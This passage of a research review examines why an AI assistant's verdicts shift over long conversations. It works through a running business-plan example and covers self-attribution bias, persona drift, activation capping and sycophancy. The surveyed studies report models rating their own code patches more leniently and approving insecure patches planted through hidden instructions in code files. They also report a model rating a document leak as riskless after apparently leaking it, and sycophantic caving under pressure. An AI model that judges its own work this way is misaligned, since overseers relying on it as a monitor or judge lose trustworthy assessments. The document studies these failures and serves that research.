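For one set of patches, the researchers could check the ratings against the software's official tests. They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches with a statistic called the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $r_{\text{pass}}$ and $r_{\text{fail}}$ are the ratings of a randomly chosen passing patch and a randomly chosen failing one, then

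$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and one that rates at random has an AUROC of 0.5. The judge's AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Counting each tie as half an error, the judge misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a new context, and about 11 in 100 when it rated a patch in the reply that produced it.

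The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. If every patch had gained two points, the average would have risen but the ranking would have stayed the same. This is another reason for the bicycle shop to test the assistant on bad plans as well as good ones.

In one setting, the researchers hid instructions in the code files that led the model to write insecure patches. The model was then five times more likely to approve such a patch when the transcript presented it as the model's own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 after it had apparently leaked the document. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

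Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect by itself. When the patch stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings typically differed by half a point or less. Adding "you helped me write this" to a new chat about the shop would therefore be a poor way to imitate the long conversation.

The researchers also tested many pairings of writer and judge, and the inflation was concentrated in cases where a model judged a patch it had really written. In the terms used for conversation histories, the bias is strongest *on-policy*, when a model judges text it has just generated.

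The AUROC figures seem to support this, since the value stayed at 0.99 when the judge rated another model's patches in its own assistant turn. But the paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge. According to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, while according to the text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in both cases. If the caption is right, the judge changed along with the authorship, and some of the difference in results could come from differences between the two models. This problem doesn't affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89, because those figures all come from the same judge rating its own patches, presented in different ways.

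The bias can change direction when the model didn't write the text presented as its own. In a test with ready-made essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten models rated an essay as *more* harmful on average when it appeared as their own. Gemma 3 27B rated essays 2.42 points out of 10 more harmful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful. An experimenter who writes the assistant's praise by hand could therefore miss the effect of praise the model generated itself, or mistake its direction.

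Models may also fail to correct an error in their own output that they would correct if it came from an outside source. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Tsui and colleagues on this "self-correction blind spot". To test for it in the shop example, the experimenter could put the same arithmetic mistake about the rent in an assistant message in one arm and a user message in the other, and count how often the model points it out in each.

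Most of the self-attribution tests involved one or two turns, and the researchers did not study long agent sessions. The results show that a transcript can change how a model judges its own work, but not how strong the effect would be eighteen turns after a compliment.

### Repeating earlier replies

Agents can start repeating themselves over a long session. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this *conversational inertia*, a tendency to imitate one's own earlier replies as if they were examples to follow. They tested three models on eight tasks, such as navigating a maze and shopping on a website, and varied how much of the session each model could see.

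| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | History cleared regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The numbers are average scores over the eight tasks. For the last column, the software cut the history to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored only slightly lower with the full history than with the last six rounds, and it scored higher with the full history on two tasks, including the shopping task.

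A shorter history removes more than the model's own replies, so these scores don't prove that imitation is the cause. Wan and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. While writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, the model attended unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its previous replies. This is consistent with copying, but attention patterns alone can't establish what caused an action. The "Acknowledged." experiment by Li and colleagues is more direct evidence that a model's own words can interfere with its later replies.

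*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) suggests that models follow their earlier replies about as closely when those replies are bad as when they are good. GPT-4o graded how closely each final answer followed the reply before it, and in most cases it found strong adherence. The grades had about the same distribution whether the earlier part of the conversation was good or bad. When a conversation ended in failure, the error usually came from an earlier reply.

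All of this concerns actions and solutions, such as an agent repeatedly turning left in a maze, rather than opinions or evaluations. But if the assistant has described the bicycle shop in glowing terms for twenty turns, the same imitation could make the paragraph it writes before the rating glowing too, and that paragraph becomes part of the context for the rating.

### An essay and the opinion that follows

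*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a method borrowed from social psychology. People who write an essay supporting a position they don't hold often move toward it afterward, especially if they feel they chose to write the essay. One explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own views.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote an essay that was favorable to Vladimir Putin, unfavorable to him, or about the normal distribution. After an instruction not to base its answers on the essay, it rated Putin on four seven-point scales. Its average rating was about one standard deviation higher after the favorable essay than after the statistics essay, and about one standard deviation lower after the unfavorable essay.

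The second experiment had 900 runs. In half of them, the prompt told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, it said the model could choose freely but one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the change in the rating, in standard deviations, compared with the matching control essay.

| Essay about Putin | Told which to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | +0.95 | +1.24 |
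| Unfavorable | −0.81 | −1.09 |

So about three quarters of the change occurred without any offer of a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be a "context window effect", in which positive text makes further positive text more likely. They attribute the extra change to something like human dissonance and take it as a sign of something analogous to a self, though they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one. Differences in essay quality, as scored by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice.

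Cummins and colleagues, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject that interpretation. They point out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, so a model can be sensitive to being offered a choice without having anything like a self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they described mimicry of human dissonance and never claimed sentience, and they present new data against the context-window explanation.

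The objection seems right, at least about the design, because offering a choice also changed the words in the context. The design also lacks an important condition, in which GPT-4o rates Putin after reading the same essay presented as someone else's work. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs shifted after they merely read political texts, so some of the change after the Putin essays might have occurred even if someone else had written them.

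The study also describes its effects as far larger than those in people, but this is less impressive than it sounds because effect size is the difference in averages divided by the spread of the ratings. Repeated runs of one model on one question tend to give similar ratings, while people's opinions of Putin vary more. A small change in the average can therefore produce a large effect size for the model.

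The dispute over selfhood doesn't matter much for checking a model's verdicts. Either way, GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the view in an essay it had written on request, even though it had been told to disregard the essay. Anyone who has asked an assistant to write a sales pitch for the bicycle shop should be wary of a rating it gives later in the same chat.

### How a model can both cling and cave

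*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports two tendencies in one experiment. Models stick to their earlier answers, and they also give in when a user argues, although the two seem to conflict.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. After answering, the model received advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and then gave a final answer. The researchers controlled whether the adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or took no position. The first answer stayed visible to the model in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the other half.

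The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The hidden condition works as a control, because a model that can't see its first answer may pick a different one by chance. With the answer visible, the model never switched when the adviser agreed or said nothing, so all the switches came from the third of cases in which the adviser disagreed. The switch rate in those cases must have been about 39%.

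To judge whether the model gave advice the right weight, the researchers compared it with an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the initial confidence in an answer, $a$ the adviser's accuracy and $p'$ the updated confidence, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \pm \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

with a plus sign for agreement and a minus sign for disagreement. Someone who is 75% confident and hears from an adviser with 70% accuracy should move to 87.5% if the adviser agrees and about 56% if the adviser disagrees. On this scale of log-odds, the two steps are equally large. The models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice.

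A simple sketch shows how the two tendencies fit together. Let seeing its own answer add $s$ to a model's log-odds, and let the model multiply the weight of opposing advice by $w$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + s - w\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

With invented values of $s = 1$ and $w = 2.5$, a model that starts at 75% confidence becomes overconfident once its own answer is in the transcript, rising to 89% even though it has learned nothing new. If the same 70%-accurate adviser then disagrees, the model overreacts and its confidence falls to about 50%, below the ideal reasoner's 56%.

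This experiment used short factual questions and an adviser that wasn't the user. A request to reconsider a business plan involves politeness as well as evidence, so the sizes of the two effects could be quite different in that setting. Kumaran and colleagues did report similar behavior in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they used the same two mechanisms to explain results on a different kind of task.

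### The compliment at turn 22

How much should the compliment at turn 22 count at turn 40? The assistant based it on the conversation up to that point, and all of that text is still available at turn 40. Let $E$ be that text and $G$ the claim that the plan is good. Then

$$P(G \mid E, \text{compliment}) = P(G \mid E)$$

because the compliment contains no information about the shop beyond what is in $E$. Counting it as a further reason to like the plan counts the same evidence twice. The exception is a reply that did useful work, such as adding up the rent and wages, which the model might not repeat before giving its rating. "Really well thought through" doesn't contain any work of that kind.

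To measure the compliment's effect, the experimenter can copy the transcript up to the assistant's reply at turn 22 and generate that reply forty times. Some replies will praise the plan and others will be more cautious. All come from the same model and the same earlier text, so it is random which copy gets which kind. This avoids the problem with praise written by hand, because the model wrote every reply. The experimenter then pastes the one-page plan into each copy and asks for a rating.

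Suppose 28 replies praise the plan and are followed by an average rating of 7.1, while 12 are cautious and are followed by an average of 6.3. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. The praise probably raised the rating, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If all 40 replies praise the plan, there is no comparison group, so the experimenter would have to edit the replies after all.

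Someone also has to read the cautious replies. If only those replies mention that the rent looks high, the lower ratings may come from a sound argument about rent. Comparing only replies that make the same factual points removes this difference but leaves fewer replies to compare.

In this version of the test, the model gives its rating right after turn 22. To test whether the effect lasts until turn 40, the experimenter can add the user's remaining messages and let the model write new replies. Those replies may contain more praise, which is one way an early compliment could influence a late verdict. Keeping the original replies from turns 23 to 40 in every copy would measure only the compliment's direct effect, and some of those replies might refer to praise that has been removed.

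If a user who distrusts the 8 asks "Isn't that too generous?" and the assistant drops to a 5, it could be correcting an inflated rating or just giving in. To find out more, the user can make two copies of the chat after the 8 and ask in one whether the rating is too high and in the other whether it is too low. If the assistant goes down to 5 in the first copy and up to 9 in the second, it is responding to the question, and neither number is much evidence about the shop.

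## Checking for persona drift during the conversation

Developers first train a language model to continue all kinds of text, so it can write as all kinds of speakers. They then train it to write by default as one of them, a helpful and careful assistant. *Persona drift* is movement away from that character during a conversation, perhaps toward an enthusiastic friend. It is one possible cause of the bicycle shop's 8.

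A friend and a careful assistant might judge the same plan by different standards. Experiments that assign a model a persona in the prompt provide some evidence that character affects verdicts. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, a "lenient" persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59% but changed Qwen3 14B's by only 0.11 points. The lenient prompt also told the judge to forgive errors, so it changed the standards directly. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) gave personas to models that judge search results. The effect on their agreement with human judges varied with the model, the data and the role.

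Nobody assigned a role in the shop chat, so any drift there would have to come from the conversation. Early research looked at how well models keep an assigned character. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself. They attributed this to the model's attention to its system prompt weakening over the conversation. Later results varied. According to a review by Ding and colleagues, one study found that drift leveled off in dialogues of 8 to 10 turns, and another found that larger models drifted more.

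### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the *activations* of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked whether the replies really played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did. They also averaged the activations over replies the model gave as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between that default average and the average over the roles:

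$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_r$ is the average activation for role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles the model fully played. The inner product $\langle h, v \rangle$ gives the position of any activation $h$ along the axis, and higher values are closer to the assistant.

The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most, and it closely resembled this axis. In Qwen and Llama, "evaluator" and "reviewer" were among the roles nearest its assistant end, while bohemians, ghosts and bards were at the other end. So it's plausible that a model moving away from the assistant end also becomes less like a careful reviewer, though this doesn't show that its ratings change.

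Artificially pushing the activations away from the assistant end changed how the models described themselves. When asked to act as a debugger, Qwen normally called itself Qwen. After the push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each lasting up to 15 turns, and repeated the whole set with three different models as the user. Coding and writing caused only slight drift. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three tested models moved well away from the assistant end.

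The text of the user's latest message alone predicted much of a model's position on the axis in its next reply, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77. This suggests that drift does not simply build up with the number of turns. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

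This is evidence against the idea that drift simply accumulates over a conversation, but it does not rule that out. The analysis pooled all four kinds of conversation, and a single message is usually enough to tell which kind it came from, so part of the high $R^2$ may just reflect the difference between coding and therapy. The prediction also left out the model's previous position, so it can't show that the earlier conversation has no further effect. The latest message predicted little of the *change* in position since the previous reply, with an $R^2$ of 0.10. A cleaner test would send the same message after one turn and after fifteen.

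One of their case studies does suggest that drift can reverse within a conversation. Qwen began by playing an information broker who dealt in insider trading, which put it far from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's usual range. It had answered the earlier unethical requests every time, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

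In the shop chat, the complaints about the manager might draw the assistant away from its usual character. But in the last message, the user shares a one-page plan and asks for a rating out of 10. That bounded task might bring the assistant back before it gives a number.

A persona's distance from the assistant also doesn't determine how the model will behave. When the researchers assigned roles and then asked harmful questions, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Likewise, a fellow enthusiast and a hard-nosed investor could be equally far from the assistant and rate the bicycle shop very differently.

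### Activation capping

To keep models near the assistant, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when its position on the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $\tau = 3$. An activation of $(1, 0.5)$ has the position $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, which is 2 below the threshold. The formula adds $2v$, giving $(2.2, 2.1)$, which has the position 3. An activation of $(3, 4)$ has the position 5, so it stays the same. The formula never changes the part of an activation at right angles to the axis.

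A model computes in successive stages called layers, and the researchers capped eight of them in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. They tested both models on 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona to draw out harmful replies. With the best settings, capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, math, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

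The case closest to an evaluation involves a simulated user who believed they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first but eventually told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, Qwen stayed measured. This was only one conversation, and Qwen wrote new replies throughout the replay, so its later caution could have come partly from its earlier cautious replies as well as from the capping at that moment.

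All three models have open weights, which the method requires, and they are now old. Only Qwen was trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers switched its reasoning mode off. We don't know how far current commercial models drift along such an axis.

### Long programming sessions

Coding caused little drift in those short conversations, but real programming sessions can run for hundreds of turns. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly software work, with 28 to 2,484 user turns each. They tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 turns, using the method described earlier of asking on a copy.

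The main questions were ones like "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A fully hedged reply, typical of an assistant, gets the top score of 3, and one that picks Python without hedging gets a 0. For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Among the models tested at all 12 points in the session, the largest drop was 0.83, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Cohere's Command R7B scored 0.15 points higher after the real session.

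Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no change, and Ding and colleagues consider the reason for this the most pressing open question. The small change may be partly because the model scored only 0.88 after filler. It was already answering these questions in a personal way, so its score had less room to fall.

The results from all 57 sessions are weaker. Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in those sessions, had an average drop of 0.165 points. Across five judge models, the estimate ranged from a drop of 0.166 to a rise of 0.116, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all. Newer models do not seem to be consistently steadier. September 2026 tests on ten sessions found drops of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

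Models that do change can do so very early. The table shows the drop in score compared with filler after a given number of messages. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way.

| Model | 1 message | 5 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
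| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Across the 57 sessions, the drop was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly later. Sycophancy seems to follow a different pattern, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that 57% to 63% of the clearest failures came in the last two of five replies.

Summarizing the session didn't reliably reset the models' manner either. In 169 cases where the software replaced earlier messages with a summary, the average drop changed by only 0.03 points. A summarized long chat is therefore no substitute for a fresh context.

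### What the change in manner depends on

The effects of the shuffled and unrelated sessions mentioned earlier differed from the real session's by less than 0.02 points on average, so the change can't depend much on the history of a particular collaboration. For Sonnet 5, the drop was 0.684 points compared with an empty context, but only 0.200 compared with placeholder text. Most of the difference from a new chat therefore appeared even with long, meaningless text.

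If ratings behaved the same way, the businesslike control conversation about another subject would shift the bicycle shop's rating about as much as the friendly one. Comparing the two conversations would then cancel out this kind of drift, and any difference between their ratings would need another explanation.

The drift also appeared only on certain kinds of questions. Ding and colleagues asked 22 of the models five factual questions, such as 7 times 8 and the capital of France, and 21 showed no gap. Rating a business plan falls somewhere between answering a factual question and choosing a favorite programming language, because the rating depends on facts about rent and prices but leaves room for taste.

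Ding and colleagues also tested two of the models that Lu and colleagues studied. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed after the long coding session, which fits the earlier finding that coding causes little drift. But Qwen 3 32B scored lower after all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.469 points. Ding and colleagues tried to correct this by pushing Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end of the axis. The activations moved as intended, but the score fell by another 0.24 points.

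The result shows that a model's position on the axis doesn't always match the manner of its answers. Its verdicts could differ from what either would suggest. The result doesn't show that capping would fail, because this push was at a single layer in the middle of the model, whereas Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers.

### A short reminder and its placebos

Ding and colleagues also tested a much simpler remedy, a short exchange of about 78 tokens inserted between the session and the question. A user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and a scripted reply acknowledges this. A second message makes a programming request, and the reply gives only a one-line answer.

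As placebos, they used exchanges with the same structure that didn't mention the model's character and asked for things like unit conversions. They also tried leaving out the demonstration and giving the instructions once before the session and once right before the question. The scores below are for Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

| What the researchers inserted | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
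| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| Instructions given twice | 2.99 |

The reminder nearly restored the top score, and in a separate test with Sonnet 4.5 its effect had not faded after 20 more turns. But the placebos produced roughly a quarter to almost half of the gain, so any brief, orderly exchange produces some of it. On a set of strict formatting tasks, a placebo did about as well as the reminder. Answers were in the right format 89.4% of the time with the placebo, 90.2% with the reminder, and 82.1% with neither.

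The reminder also nearly gives away the answer, because the model reads that it has no aesthetic preferences just before it is asked about its preferences. A high score afterward shows that the model followed a recent instruction, which is a much weaker result than a return to careful judgment.

Someone checking the shop's rating could make the same mistake. Suppose the user writes "Remember, you're an impartial reviewer" at turn 40, and the rating falls from 8 to 6. The assistant may have drifted, but the same reminder might also lower the rating in a new chat, where the assistant has had no time to drift. The user would have to add the reminder to both chats, and only a larger fall in the long one would suggest that the reminder reversed drift.

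### When both sides are enthusiastic

Conversations between two models are an extreme case of mutual influence, because neither side stops out of boredom or fatigue. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the effect compounds.

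Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. An *attractor state* is a pattern of behavior that conversations tend to settle into whatever their topic. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Another model scored the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement.

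Each model ended up in a characteristic state when it talked to a copy of itself, and different models usually moved toward each other when paired. On a scale from 0 (the model ends where it would with its own copy) to 1 (it ends where its partner would with the partner's own copy), GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Flattery also spread between models, which flattered more than usual when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

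An enthusiastic user might influence an assistant's tone in a similar way, though people don't always return compliments. The models also answered a fixed questionnaire after each turn, giving their position on the topic from 1 to 5, and these answers are more relevant to ratings. When the models had no assigned side, their positions settled at different levels but didn't become steadily more extreme. In the debates, some models moved toward the middle or changed sides, while Grok 4.1's replies became more like its partners' in content and style, but it kept its position. An assistant could likewise pick up the bicycle enthusiast's excitement and keep its rating of the plan at 5.

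### Connecting character to verdicts

These studies mostly measure character and style. Ko and Geiping's questionnaire comes closest to measuring an evaluative judgment, but it covers a topic the models have just spent the conversation arguing over. None of the studies has a model rate the same proposal before and after its character has drifted.

Activation capping makes such an experiment possible, at least with an open-weight model. The experimenter takes one fixed transcript of the shop conversation and asks for ratings at turn 40 with and without capping. Because capping might change ratings by itself, the same comparison is necessary in a fresh context. With invented numbers:

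| | Fresh context | After forty turns | Verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without capping | 5.2 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| With capping | 5.3 | 6.9 | 1.6 |

Capping reduces the shift by 0.6 points, which would be the part that depends on movement along the axis. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the uncertainty in this figure would be about ±0.9 points with 20 ratings per cell and about ±0.4 with 100.

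Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. One is to cap activations along a random direction, with a threshold that changes them by about as much as the original cap does, to test whether any interference of that size lowers ratings. The other is to record how often the original cap takes effect. If it never does, the rating will not change, and the experiment will show only that this conversation did not make the assistant drift below the threshold.

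The result may also depend on when the capping starts. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later tokens draw on. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier positions. If the experimenter caps only the final reply, the stored results from the first forty turns will still reflect any drift that occurred there. Capping from the first token would also remove that influence, so comparing the two versions would show whether drift affects how the model processes the conversation or only how it writes the rating.

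With a commercial model, the experimenter can't see or change activations and has to rely on what the assistant writes. The experimenter can make two copies of the chat, ask "Have you ever fixed a bicycle yourself?" in one, and request the rating in the other. If the assistant claims to have fixed a bicycle, it has left its usual character. Over many conversations, the experimenter could see whether ratings rise more in those where the assistant makes such claims. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that drift raised the ratings, since a very friendly user could cause both.

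## Deciding whether a changed verdict was justified

The bicycle shop plan gets an average score of 5.2 in a fresh context and 7.4 after the forty turns. We can know what caused the increase without knowing whether new facts, such as the partner's salary, justified it.

According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), a shift is justified if the evidence available to the model at the time supported it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer, and a user who merely insists that the shop will do well may happen to be right.

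Counting changed answers doesn't show which changes were justified. In Geng and colleagues' persuasion experiments, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when another model supplied facts, and some of those changes may have been reasonable. But it also changed 65.7% after appeals to empathy and 60.8% after appeals to values, so the kind of reason seems to have mattered fairly little.

A model that never changes its verdict is no better. Shapira and colleagues gave models factual questions, each with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own and was correct half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion in 78% of cases when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. A test of sycophancy alone would favor Opus 5, even though Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from sources described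 as trustworthy.

### Comparing both verdicts with the outcome

The strongest test is to check which verdict came closer to the truth, but this requires a question with a definite answer. No later event can show that a plan deserved a 6, so the experimenter should ask for the probability that the shop will still be open in two years. With many plans, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

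Here $p_i$ is the probability of survival the model gave shop $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the shop survived and 0 if it closed. Lower scores are better.

Suppose 100 such shops open and 40 survive. In a fresh context, the model gives each one a 40% chance, for a score of 0.24. If long conversations only raise its estimate to 60% for every shop, the score worsens to 0.28. But if the conversations also reveal something useful, the model might give 60% to 50 shops, of which 30 survive, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 survive. The score then improves to 0.20.

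One shop's outcome isn't enough to tell whether a changed forecast was justified, because if the shop survives, the more optimistic forecast looks better whatever the reason for it. Outcomes also take years. People who got a discouraging forecast may never open their shops, so the plans with known outcomes are not a representative sample.

Expert labels are quicker to collect. Experienced shopkeepers could rate the plan using the page and the relevant facts, without seeing the jokes or the assistant's ratings. Experts disagree too, so it makes sense to collect several ratings and report how much they differ.

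### Giving a fresh context the same facts

Without an outcome or a label, the next best test is to give a new chat the same information. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings goes through the forty turns and lists everything that bears on the plan, including bad news such as a competitor on the same street. They leave out thanks, praise and the assistant's opinions, but keep any useful calculations. The experimenter then pastes the page and the list into the new chat.

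| What the model reads | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The page alone | 5.2 |
| The page and the list of facts | 6.0 |
| The forty turns and the page | 7.4 |

With these invented numbers, the facts account for 0.8 points of the shift and leave 1.4 unexplained. With 20 ratings in each row and a standard deviation of 1.0, both figures are uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. (The 6.8 supposed earlier for facts without warmth came after a long conversation, so it also included any effect of length.)

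Some of the unexplained 1.4 points may still be justified, because the list may be incomplete. A second reader can look for omissions, and the experimenter can add them and run the test again. The model may also have given the partner's salary too much weight, in which case some of the 0.8 points are unjustified.

To check for this, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model's updated probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. If $X$ is the shop's survival and $E$ is the fact about the salary, the consistent answer is

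$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose the model gives the shop a 40% chance of surviving before the salary comes up. It also estimates that 60% of surviving shops and 40% of failing ones have an owner with that kind of support. The formula then gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. If the model instead gives 65% once the salary comes up, it has raised the chance more than its own estimates justify. Those estimates could still be wrong, so this tests consistency rather than accuracy.

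Atwell and colleagues also matched the information in a large set of judgments about morals, cultural norms and how conversations would end. Every condition contained the same evidence. One had no opinion, one added the opinion of a named third party, and one presented that opinion as the user's own. The table shows how far the probability moved toward the opinion, in log-odds. (Starting from 50%, a rise of 0.1 leads to about 52%, and a rise of 0.5 to about 62%.)

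| Model | Third party's opinion instead of none | User's opinion instead of third party's | User's opinion instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.061 | +0.115 | +0.176 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.480 | +0.079 | +0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.078 | +0.523 | +0.448 |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion, while almost all of Llama's occurred only when the user held it. To check for this difference in the shop example, the experimenter could add "the owner thinks the rent is affordable" to the list of facts in one fresh arm and "I think the rent is affordable" in another.

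The paper also reports that when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, stating the user's opinion increased its error relative to Bayes' rule. This follows from how the researchers selected these cases, because raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error. Across all cases, the error rose for some models and fell for others.

An unexplained shift isn't necessarily an attempt to please the user, either. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim influenced the answers about equally in both cases, so the models may have given the claim too much weight as evidence. But these were factual questions, and the researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism causes overly positive feedback on a user's work, which is closer to the shop's rating.

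In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) instead remove new evidence altogether. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim, and discarded any prompt that either of two judge models flagged as containing new evidence. The same two judges estimated how much support each reply expressed for the claim. The Pander Score is the slope of the log-odds of the reply's support on the log-odds of the user's belief, times 100. With a score of 20, if the user's belief rises from 50% to 90%, the reply's support rises from 50% to about 61%.

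Among the flagship models of August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. They rose to 19 and 70 when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. So an assistant that questions the shop's rent in conversation might still call it affordable when asked to write a loan application. Botas and colleagues used only single prompts and warn that a model too rigid to respond to evidence would also score well.

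### Whether the rise was predictable

The weakest test needs neither an outcome nor a list of facts. It rests on a rule of probability that a rational judge's expected later probability equals its present one. Let $H$ be the claim that the shop survives, and let $e$ stand for each thing the conversation might reveal. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[P(H \mid e)] = \sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H, e) = P(H)$$

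The middle step uses the definition of conditional probability. The last step adds up the probability of survival over everything the conversation might reveal.

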